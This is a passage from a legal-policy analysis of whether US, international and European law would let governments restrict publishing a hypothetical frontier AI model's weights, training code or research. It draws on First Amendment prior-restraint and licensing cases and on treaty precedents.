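In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused in May 2025, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also let product-defect claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. Barthold calls her reasoning contrary to law and logic. The ruling was an early one by a single trial judge, and no appeals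 court reviewed it because the case later settled.

Other rulings on AI companies have not addressed whether weights are speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported in March that a court had found a California law on disclosing training data probably constitutional because it concerns commercial information for customers. Another federal judge mostly sided with Anthropic in its lawsuit over the Trump administration's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, according to GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic's First Amendment Rights*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and EFF had argued that the government was punishing it for saying so publicly, a claim that does not depend on whether weights are speech.

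### Four things Heron's owner might publish

Suppose Heron's owner is an American company that wants to publish a research paper about Heron's training method, along with the training code and the weights. It might also publish the weights as a protest, with a manifesto against AI regulation attached. The table shows how three of the positions apply to each item. The Third Circuit has not considered any of these items, so its column is a prediction.

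| Item | Rozenshtein | Third Circuit's approach | Paradis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Speech | Speech | Speech |
| Training code | Speech, if people can read it | Speech, if the owner publishes it to explain the method | Usually instructions, with weaker protection |
| Weights file | Not speech | Probably not speech, if the purpose is to run Heron | Speech, with the strongest protection |
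| Weights file as a protest | Speech, but the government can still win | Possibly speech | Speech, with the strongest protection |

Everyone agrees that the First Amendment protects the research paper, although Mark and Scher think a court might give less protection to research done for commercial reasons. A well-funded foreign developer might learn a great deal from the paper. A person with little money or skill couldn't do anything with it, but might do harm with the model's weights.

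The writers disagree about whether code or weights deserve more protection. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. Paradis takes the opposite view, because he regards most algorithms as instructions and weights as a representation of a body of human writing. Courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions for evading taxes or making illegal drugs. Paradis's position is hard to reconcile with the Third Circuit's, since Krause took into account whether people can read the code.

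Rozenshtein reaches a different result when someone publishes the weights as a protest, because publication then expresses opposition to the law. He thinks the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to silencing the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Otherwise, anyone could defeat the ban by attaching a slogan to the file. The owner could also make the same protest by publishing a manifesto alone or with the weights of a harmless model.

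## Which restrictions on publication could survive in a US court?

Even if a court decided that the First Amendment covers Heron's weights, the government could still restrict them if it had a good enough reason and a fair procedure. A city may require a permit for a parade, for example, even though the Amendment covers marching in the street. To restrict research papers, which are clearly speech, the government would certainly need both a good enough reason and a fair procedure.

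### Stopping publication in advance

A *prior restraint* is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing the speaker afterwards. American judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, because such restraints keep the public from seeing what the government objects to. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a Minneapolis scandal sheet. The justices allowed for a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

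In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that a former analyst had leaked. The Nixon administration obtained court orders that halted the series for about two weeks. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified the orders. Mark and Scher point out that classifying the documents did not by itself restrain the newspaper, so the government had to ask judges to stop it.

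Lawyers mostly remember Justice Potter Stewart's test, which was whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the Court's rule. Stewart wrote only for himself and one other justice, but the *Times* would have lost without their votes. A government trying to stop the publication of Heron would struggle to prove that damage would "surely" follow or that it would be "immediate". Testers can show that a model would help somebody plan an attack, but not that anyone will carry one out soon.

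The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article that the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He forbade publication, reasoning that mistakenly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation, which would be worse than mistakenly violating the magazine's rights.

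About six months later another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, and his ruling does not bind other judges. Lawyers defending an order against Heron would cite his reasoning about the consequences of a mistake, while Heron's owner would point out that the order against *The Progressive* became useless once someone else published.

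### What a licensing system needs

The leading case on licences is about cinema. Maryland required theatres to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It did not forbid states to review films in advance, but it demanded three safeguards:

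- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- The court must decide promptly.
- The censor has to prove that the law allows the ban. The theatre does not have to prove that the film is harmless.

A 1971 case about obscene imports suggests how short the deadlines must be. The Supreme Court upheld a customs law by reading it to give the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide, a total of 74 days. Suppose Heron's owner opened hosted access on the day it applied for a licence to publish the weights. If the best open-weight model trails by 93 days, as Raschka estimated in December 2026, a foreign equivalent would be less than three weeks away when the court's time ran out.

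The encryption rules of the 1990s did not have these safeguards. In its withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit objected that officials could delay some applications indefinitely and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The Supreme Court requires less of permit rules that do not depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let Chicago require permits for park events with more than 50 people without following *Freedman*, because the city had adequate standards and applicants could challenge a refusal in court.

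*Freedman* fits films better than it fits AI models. A theatre can show a film a month late if the censors wrongly hold it back, but nobody can recall Heron's weights if a judge wrongly lets its owner publish them. Because the government bears the burden of proof, the owner wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, even though a cautious government would want to wait in that case.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

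Even if the procedure is fair, a court will ask whether the restriction itself is justified. Most rules that depend on what someone says face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to tailor the rule narrowly to it. Content-neutral rules face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements depends on content, while a ban on broadcasting any such announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

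The government must also show that its rule would reduce harm. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, which applied intermediate scrutiny to cable television rules, the Supreme Court required evidence that the harm was real and that the law would reduce it in a "direct and material way". If a Chinese model as capable as Heron is free to download, Heron's owner can argue that a ban restricts its speech without protecting anyone. Such a bypass would weaken the government's legal case as well as its policy. An international agreement that kept equivalent models off the internet would make an American restriction easier to defend in court.

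The Supreme Court gave the government more leeway in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). Congress had forbidden app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Congress feared that China could use the app to collect data on its 170 million American users and manipulate what they saw. The Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and relied only on the concern about data collection. This allowed it to treat the law as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny.

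The justices gave substantial deference to the government's prediction that China might take TikTok's data, and did not require proof that it already had. A government restricting Heron would want the same deference for its prediction that terrorists might use the model. However, the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and ByteDance could keep TikTok running in America by selling it. A flat ban on publishing Heron would give the owner no comparable way to comply, but a licensing requirement would, if the owner could make the model safe enough to qualify.

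### Licensing a release and classifying research

Mark and Scher used these cases to compare two policies. One was a licence to release a model, similar to the approvals that American regulators require for new aircraft and drugs. The other was a system for classifying AI research, so that scientists could publish certain findings only after the government declassified them.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the licence as an "administrative" prior restraint, which can stand if it has safeguards like those in *Freedman*. A classification order would be a "classic" prior restraint, like the orders against the *Times*, and would have to meet Stewart's test. They think the government could meet that test only with hard evidence. In *Progressive* the government could point to the known power of hydrogen bombs, but when they wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction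 by AI.

A licence would still have to pass one of the two levels of scrutiny, depending on how the government tests models. If a model fails because it writes instructions for a biological weapon, the rule looks content-based, and strict scrutiny would probably apply. Mark and Scher believe the rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States.

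*Holder* supports Mark and Scher's argument less than they suggest. The charity wanted to work directly with named terrorist groups, and the Court emphasised that its members could still say whatever they liked independently. Heron's owner would publish to everybody without coordinating with any terrorist. Mark and Scher's better argument is that lower courts since *Bernstein* have usually upheld restrictions on what software does, whether or not they considered the software speech. In 2008, for example, a federal judge in Arizona refused to throw out charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

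Their conclusion about licences is plausible for a rule limited to a few very capable models, but it is not settled law. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a summary of the same project, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point and says the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

#### The Atomic Energy Act

For research, Mark and Scher look to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under this law, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as somebody discovers it, even if they are a professor with no government funding. Officials can declassify it later and have gradually released a good deal. The 1954 version of the act generally barred the exchange of such data with other countries until there were "effective and enforceable international safeguards". Congress could write a similar condition into a law on AI research and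 relax the secrecy once an agreement was in place.

The act shows that Congress can create such a system and keep it for 80 years, but not that the system is constitutional. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it, and *Progressive* is the only case that tested it directly against the First Amendment. Prosecutors also avoid relying on the act, since a trial could reveal more secrets than the original leak. In 2008, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage instead, even though some of the documents he had passed to Israel contained secret nuclear data.

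Nuclear secrecy was also more effective because someone who learned how to design a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium to build it, whereas someone who reads how Heron's owner trained it can rent the chips they need.

#### Permission from Congress

According to Mark and Scher, neither policy could begin under existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. A president who tried to license AI models through an old statute would probably lose in court, even if weights were not speech.

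A new agency would also be slow. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and another 90 days in final review. That is up to 240 days, or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Eight months is longer than AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, so a rule written for Heron might take effect after an equivalent was public. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should.

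### Building in the safeguards before a court asks

In October 2026 Vagle argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. If the Supreme Court later decided that they are speech, courts could strike down a licensing law without these protections, perhaps in a lawsuit over the model that most worried the government. If it decided that they are not, the government would have given up some speed and discretion by including the protections, and developers would have had a fairer hearing than the Constitution required.

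Washington's practice in 2026 was very different from this. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June through a confidential letter with no deadline, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law normally used to challenge agencies in court. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, and it is hard for an applicant to dispute a refusal without knowing the standard. Conner (2026) noted at the time, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it was also unclear which models the framework covered.

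Several proposals would fix parts of this problem. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* asks the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model, including the capabilities that would trigger a review, and asks Congress to write those criteria into law. An article in War on the Rocks recommends a narrow emergency power that requires written findings, strict time limits and court review, with the burden of proof on the government throughout.

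In a law along these lines, Congress might define the danger in advance, for example as substantial help to a novice trying to make a listed pathogen. Heron's owner would submit the weights to the agency, which would have 30 days to approve publication or sue. If it sued, the weights would stay offline for up to 60 more days while a judge heard the evidence, some of it in private. The agency would have to prove that Heron meets the definition. If the judge had not ruled after those 60 days, the owner could publish.

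The last step will alarm anyone who is afraid of Heron, but a deadline that the government can ignore would not satisfy *Freedman*. Congress could reduce the risk by making developers submit models while they are still preparing them for release, so that most of the testing could take place before the owner was ready to publish.

### Five possible rules

In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a "narrow path" for federal regulation of open-weight models. A rule's chance of surviving in court depends on what it restricts. The predictions below assume that weights are speech.

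| Rule | Likely outcome | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open weights | Courts strike it down | Weights may not be speech after all |
| Licence above a capability threshold | Survives if it has the *Freedman* safeguards | Tests of what a model writes may bring strict scrutiny |
| Secrecy orders on research papers | Fail, except in extreme cases | How far other judges would follow *Progressive* |
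| Ban on companies hosting unapproved models | Probably survives for running models, less clearly for storing files | Whether *TikTok* helps when no foreign company controls the service |
| Limits on chips | Survive | Whether Congress has authorised the particular limit |

**A ban on all open weights** would cover an economist's two-number model of house prices as well as Heron. Even under intermediate scrutiny, such a ban would restrict far more speech than is needed to prevent attacks. Congress could make publication a crime instead of requiring a licence, which might avoid the presumption against prior restraints, but it would still have to justify prosecuting the economist. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who think weights are almost never speech, accept in their Lawfare article that some laws regulating weights could be unconstitutional.

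**A licence above a capability threshold** avoids most of this problem because it leaves small and harmless models alone. Congress would have to choose how to measure capability. A threshold of 10^26 training operations does not depend on content, but it would cover large harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained with less computation. Testing what a model can do is more accurate, and hacking tests are easier to defend than biology tests, which depend on what the model writes. A developer might also demand compensation under the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A separate Lawfare article describes this as a potentially significant barrier to AI regulation, although it is unclear whether the clause covers intellectual property.

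**Secrecy orders on research papers** would restrict writing meant for human readers, so a court would probably demand proof of a specific and imminent disaster. The government can more easily silence people who have promised to keep its secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to let the agency review his writings before publication. AI researchers who work on classified projects make similar promises, but these would not normally cover a training method their company invented on its own.

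**A ban on hosting unapproved models** has a precedent in the *TikTok* law, which applies to app stores and hosting companies. Salib argues more generally that the First Amendment applies less strictly when the government regulates tools that help people speak. But the Court upheld the *TikTok* law because ByteDance could send Americans' data to China. When an American company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot does not receive the users' data, so the government would need another reason, such as evidence that customers use the model for hacking. The government would have more difficulty banning Hugging Face from storing the weights, because that would stop Americans from receiving them at all.

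**Limits on chips** are the safest of the five, because selling a chip expresses nothing. Mark and Scher consider hardware entirely outside the First Amendment. A court could still intervene if the government used chips to punish a speaker, for example by denying them to one company because its chatbot had insulted the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of large newspapers. A cap on the size of all data centres would not raise that problem, because it would not single out a speaker.

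### Could the government have forbidden the cryptographic findings?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and mentioned no government order. If OpenAI had decided to publish everything, could the government have stopped it?

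OpenAI's paper would have been mathematics for people to read, so an order against it would have been a classic prior restraint. OpenAI's lawyers would have argued first that the harm was not "immediate", as Stewart's test requires. The companies themselves wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent.

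The government's warnings conflicted. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which the administration and the companies coordinated their statements.

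However, those reassurances applied while the methods were secret. A judge would have needed to know what attackers could do after reading the paper, which depends on details the companies have not released. If criminals could have read banks' traffic within a week on rented computers, the government would have had a stronger case than in *Progressive*, because building a hydrogen bomb takes much more than a magazine article. The danger would hardly have been immediate if an attack would have taken a year in a large data centre.

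The time needed for repairs would have helped the government's case. Neither company expects to finish moving its own systems to safer standards until the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will presumably take longer. Some of the damage would have been irreparable, because anyone who had recorded old messages protected by a weak algorithm might have been able to read them.

OpenAI could have replied that an order would not keep the secret for long. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A US court cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing. The order might have ended as the one against *The Progressive* did, after somebody else published.

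The government would also have lacked a suitable statute, because the Atomic Energy Act has no equivalent for mathematics. Some justices in the Pentagon Papers case counted it against the government that Congress had not authorised the orders. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using arms-export rules to license private researchers' cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. They thought a limited review before publication might be acceptable if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards.

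A judge might well have blocked the paper for a few weeks while hearing evidence in private, and could perhaps have extended the order until the most critical systems were safe. The government would have had more trouble stopping OpenAI from naming the weak algorithms if it didn't explain how to attack them, because the people who run the affected systems need the names to know what to replace.

Officials got the secrecy they wanted without going to court, which is lawful if the companies were free to refuse. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies to suppress speech the officials dislike. Both companies knew what the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic in June, so refusing may have looked risky. But both also had their own reasons to keep quiet about attacks on systems that they and their customers use. A university mathematician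 who found the same weaknesses would depend much less on the government's goodwill, and might prefer to publish.

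## Could a treaty give the US government powers the Constitution denies it?

If the United States and China agreed to keep models like Heron off the internet, the US government could defend its restriction on Heron's owner both as a safety measure and as a way to keep its promise to China. Treaties can add to the government's powers. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a wildlife law that Congress might not have been able to pass without a treaty. But the Court has not let the government use a treaty to avoid the First Amendment's limits.

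### How the United States joins an agreement

American lawyers call an international agreement a treaty only if the Senate has approved it. Mulligan's (2023) guide for Congress, *International Law and Agreements*, explains that presidents also make binding agreements in other ways.

| Type of agreement | Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Chemical Weapons Convention |
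| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress, as for an ordinary law | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but two years later only 48 senators voted for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Presidents usually avoid treaties. By one estimate that Mulligan cites, more than 90% of US international agreements have been executive agreements.

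It is unclear whether both houses of Congress could approve an AI agreement in place of two-thirds of the Senate. Some scholars consider the two routes interchangeable, while others think arms control requires a treaty and trade does not. An agreement about AI models resembles both, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether the routes are interchangeable.

A president acting alone would have the weakest position. Courts have accepted sole executive agreements on matters such as settling financial claims against foreign governments, but forbidding an American company to publish its own model would go much further.

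### Why the agreement would also need a law

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to, and the state executed Medellín that August. The United States had an international obligation to follow the international court's ruling. But American courts can apply a treaty as law only if it is *self-executing*, meaning intended to take effect without further legislation, or if Congress passes a law to carry it out.

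The Chemical Weapons Convention is not self-executing either, as Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains, so Congress passed a separate act to apply it to people in the United States. An agreement against publishing weights would almost certainly need such an act too, because prosecutors cannot charge anyone without a statute that defines the crime and the penalty. Until Congress passed it, Heron's owner could legally publish the weights, though this might put the United States in breach of the agreement. Congress could avoid this gap by approving the agreement and passing the restriction in a single bill, as it did in 2020 for the trade deal that replaced NAFTA.

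### Individual rights

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an American army officer, in Japan. Under agreements with Britain and Japan, American military courts tried both women without a jury. The US government argued that Congress could allow such trials because they carried out the country's obligations under those agreements.

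The Supreme Court ruled for both women in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Justice Hugo Black wrote that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" on Congress, or on any other branch, free from the Constitution's limits. Otherwise, he reasoned, the president and the Senate could use a treaty to in effect amend the Constitution without the required approval of three-quarters of the states. Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, but a majority of the Court repeated his sentence in a 1988 free speech case.

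That case, *Boos v. Barry*, concerned a 1938 law that banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy in Washington if they brought the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs including "RELEASE SAKHAROV", a reference to the dissident physicist. The government argued that international law, including a 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations, obliged it to protect diplomats' dignity.

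The justices applied strict scrutiny, as they would to any other ban on political signs in the street. They assumed, without deciding, that protecting diplomats' dignity was a compelling interest, but struck down the ban anyway. Another federal law already made it a crime to harass or intimidate foreign officials, so the government could protect them without banning signs.

The Court upheld another part of the same law, which let police disperse crowds near embassies. A lower court had limited this power to crowds that threatened an embassy's security or peace. Lawyers defending a ban on Heron would compare the model to such a crowd, and Heron's owner would compare it to a sign.

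### The powers of the states

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) seems at first to contradict *Reid*. In 1913, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal courts ruled that the Constitution left the matter to the states. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the new law.

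Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes ruled for the warden. He argued that protecting birds that cross borders required both countries to act, and that without the treaty and the law there might soon be no birds left. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland* notes that the treaty power, unlike Congress's power to pass laws, is not limited to particular subjects. Holmes's opinion alarmed people who wanted firmer limits on the treaty power, and they tried and failed to amend the Constitution in the 1950s. Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* suggests that the controversy also influenced Black in *Reid*.

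*Holland* and *Reid* are compatible because Missouri and Covert made different objections. Missouri objected that protecting the birds was a job for the states, not the federal government. But the Constitution gives the power to make treaties to the federal government, so Missouri could not claim to have kept that power. Covert objected that the federal government had no power to try her without a jury. A treaty can help the federal government do something that would otherwise be left to the states, but it cannot override the First Amendment, just as it could not override Covert's right to a jury. Censoring Boos's sign would therefore be unconstitutional even with a treaty, because the First Amendment forbids both the federal government and the states from doing it.

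The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). After learning that her husband had made another woman pregnant, Carol Anne Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car. Federal prosecutors charged her under the act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six read the act as not covering an ordinary local assault, according to Bettauer (2014), in *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority*. The other three wanted to decide the constitutional question, but the majority avoided it, so *Holland* still stands.

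*Holland* would matter little for an AI agreement, because Congress can already regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which surely includes a company's release of a trillion weights on the internet. *Bond* matters more, because it affects how Congress should word the law. If Congress wants to punish a student who gives a classmate Heron on an external drive, the law should say so clearly.

### How earlier treaties dealt with the conflict

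Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires countries to outlaw war propaganda and incitement to racial or religious hatred. The First Amendment protects much of that speech. When the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, it attached a *reservation*, a statement that changes a country's obligations under a treaty. The United States' *Reservations and Declarations* states that Article 20 "does not authorize or require legislation or other action" that would restrict constitutionally protected speech. The Senate has taken similar precautions with much less controversial treaties. Mulligan quotes a condition attached to a 1999 food aid convention, which says that nothing in the convention requires the United States to do anything unconstitutional.

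When the United States makes a reservation about hate speech, other countries lose little because they can still punish hate speech at home. They would lose much more from a reservation that let American companies publish frontier weights, because anyone in China could download the files. Reservations generally need the other side's acceptance, and China would probably refuse this one or demand the same freedom for its own companies.

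The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles. Its drafters instead wrote a constitutional exception into the rules for *challenge inspections*, which one member can request when it suspects another of cheating. The inspected country must give "the greatest degree of access" it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way, and it may not use the exception to hide a violation.

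Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the government needs either consent or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause to carry out a challenge inspection. Justice Department lawyers concluded in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* that inspections with consent or a warrant satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

This compromise works better for inspections than it would for publication. An inspector who waits two days for a warrant may still find the chemical plant. But if a judge lets Heron's owner publish it, the other members can no longer stop it from spreading.

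### Two versions of a clause on publishing weights

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Member countries would have to refrain from sharing prohibited research, including by "teaching" or "publishing", and stop everyone in their territory from sharing it. An international technical body would decide which research to prohibit and could later change the prohibited categories.

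Scher and colleagues cite the laws that Congress passed to carry out the chemical weapons and ozone treaties as precedents for restricting private industry. Those laws restricted chemicals, not publications. Scher and Mark had already warned two months earlier that a system for classifying AI research would face the hardest test in First Amendment law.

A similar clause on weights might read:

> **Version 1.** Each member shall prohibit everyone in its territory from publishing the weights of an advanced AI model, or research that would help others build one. The Technical Body decides which models and research are covered.

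A US court would probably strike down a law that copied this clause. The clause restricts research papers, which are plainly speech, and it could cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones. It also doesn't require anyone to justify a refusal to a judge within a fixed time.

If the Technical Body wrote the list, the list would also probably not be American law on its own. In 2006 an environmental group asked a federal appeals court in Washington to enforce limits on a pesticide that members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed on after the United States ratified the treaty. The court refused because it considered the members' decision a political commitment rather than American law. Congress would probably have to turn each new list into law itself or authorise an American agency to do so.

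If a court struck down the law, the agreement would still bind the United States. Under international law, a country generally cannot use its own laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Heron's owner could then publish lawfully while the US government was in breach.

A safer clause would be narrower and would borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention:

> **Version 2.**
>
> 1. Each member shall require a licence to publish the weights of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a listed pathogen or carrying out a listed type of cyberattack. This article does not cover research papers.
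> 2. Each member shall decide on licences within 90 days, by a procedure that satisfies its constitution.
> 3. A member whose constitution prevents it from stopping a publication shall warn the other members in advance and take every other lawful step to reduce the danger.
> 4. No member may use paragraph 3 to hide a violation or to excuse a publication by its own government.

Congress could carry this out with a licensing law like the one outlined earlier, whose deadlines for the agency and the judge add up to 90 days. The agreement does not need to include those American procedures, and China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that set rules for its courts. Judges would probably uphold the law if they agreed with Mark and Scher that a licence with the right safeguards is constitutional. The biology test would again be the most vulnerable part.

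Under paragraph 3, the United States would not be breaking the agreement if it lost in court, but the other members would suffer many of the consequences. They might insist on a right to publish comparable models whenever an American judge allows one to be published. That would be bad for everyone, though it would give Congress a strong reason to write the law carefully. The government could also offer to pay Heron's owner to keep the weights offline, since the First Amendment does not prevent a company from voluntarily agreeing to stay silent. It would have to avoid encouraging other companies to build dangerous models in the hope of a similar payment.

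### Could a treaty still help in court?

No American court has ruled on whether an international agreement makes a restriction on AI models easier to defend, so the government would have to argue from cases on other subjects.

The government could first present the agreement as evidence that the danger is serious. If two-thirds of the Senate and the governments of both the United States and China had accepted burdensome limits, a judge might hesitate to call the threat speculative. However, the majority in *Boos* wrote that an interest does not automatically become compelling because international law recognises it. If the government could show that Heron helps novices make a pandemic virus, it would hardly need the agreement to prove the danger. The agreement would matter more if experts disagreed about the danger.

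The agreement would probably help more in showing that the restriction works. Using the lags in the delay model, Heron's owner could tell the judge that a ban by Country A alone would achieve only five months' delay. If B and C had joined, the government could claim 14 months. Holmes made a similar point about birds in *Holland*, although his case concerned the states' powers, not free speech. The government would need evidence that B and C were keeping the agreement, not just that they had signed it.

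*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) offers some support for a bolder argument. The Supreme Court upheld a restriction on a charity that wanted to teach terrorist groups peaceful methods, partly because helping such groups could strain relations with allies and undermine international cooperation against terrorism. The government could similarly argue that publishing Heron would lead China to abandon the agreement, so that one release would cause many more. A judge should be wary of this reasoning because, without a limit, it would let a president create a strong case for restricting speech simply by promising another government to restrict it, which comes close to what Black rejected in *Reid*.

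An agreement could even help Heron's owner. The ban on signs in *Boos* failed because a milder law was available, and the Court relied on Congress's own judgment that the milder law satisfied the country's international obligations. If Japan complied with an AI agreement by regulating the companies that host models, Heron's owner would ask why the United States could not do the same. Congress would then need to explain, with evidence, why regulating hosts would not be enough.

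## What may China and European governments forbid, and what do they choose to allow?

If Heron's owner were a company in Rotterdam or Beijing, it could not invoke the First Amendment. Most governments have promised in some form to respect free expression, but those promises usually leave them more room to stop a publication than the US government has.

### The international baseline

The closest thing to a worldwide rule on restricting expression is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty to which the United States attached its reservation about hate speech. The article protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Governments may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human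 Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, expects a government to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

A government that feared Heron could easily name a permitted aim, since a pandemic threatens public health. It would have more trouble showing that a ban was necessary if people could download an equivalent from another country.

The covenant's committee can criticise a government but can't overturn its laws. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. In 2001 China did ratify a companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, promising to respect the freedom that scientific research requires, but a researcher in Beijing has no realistic way to enforce that promise in court.

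### What European law permits

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the EU, and people can sue their governments under it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Article 10 protects expression but allows "formalities, conditions, restrictions or penalties" that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security, public safety and health. The court examines prior restraints very carefully, but it does not start by presuming them invalid, as American courts do.

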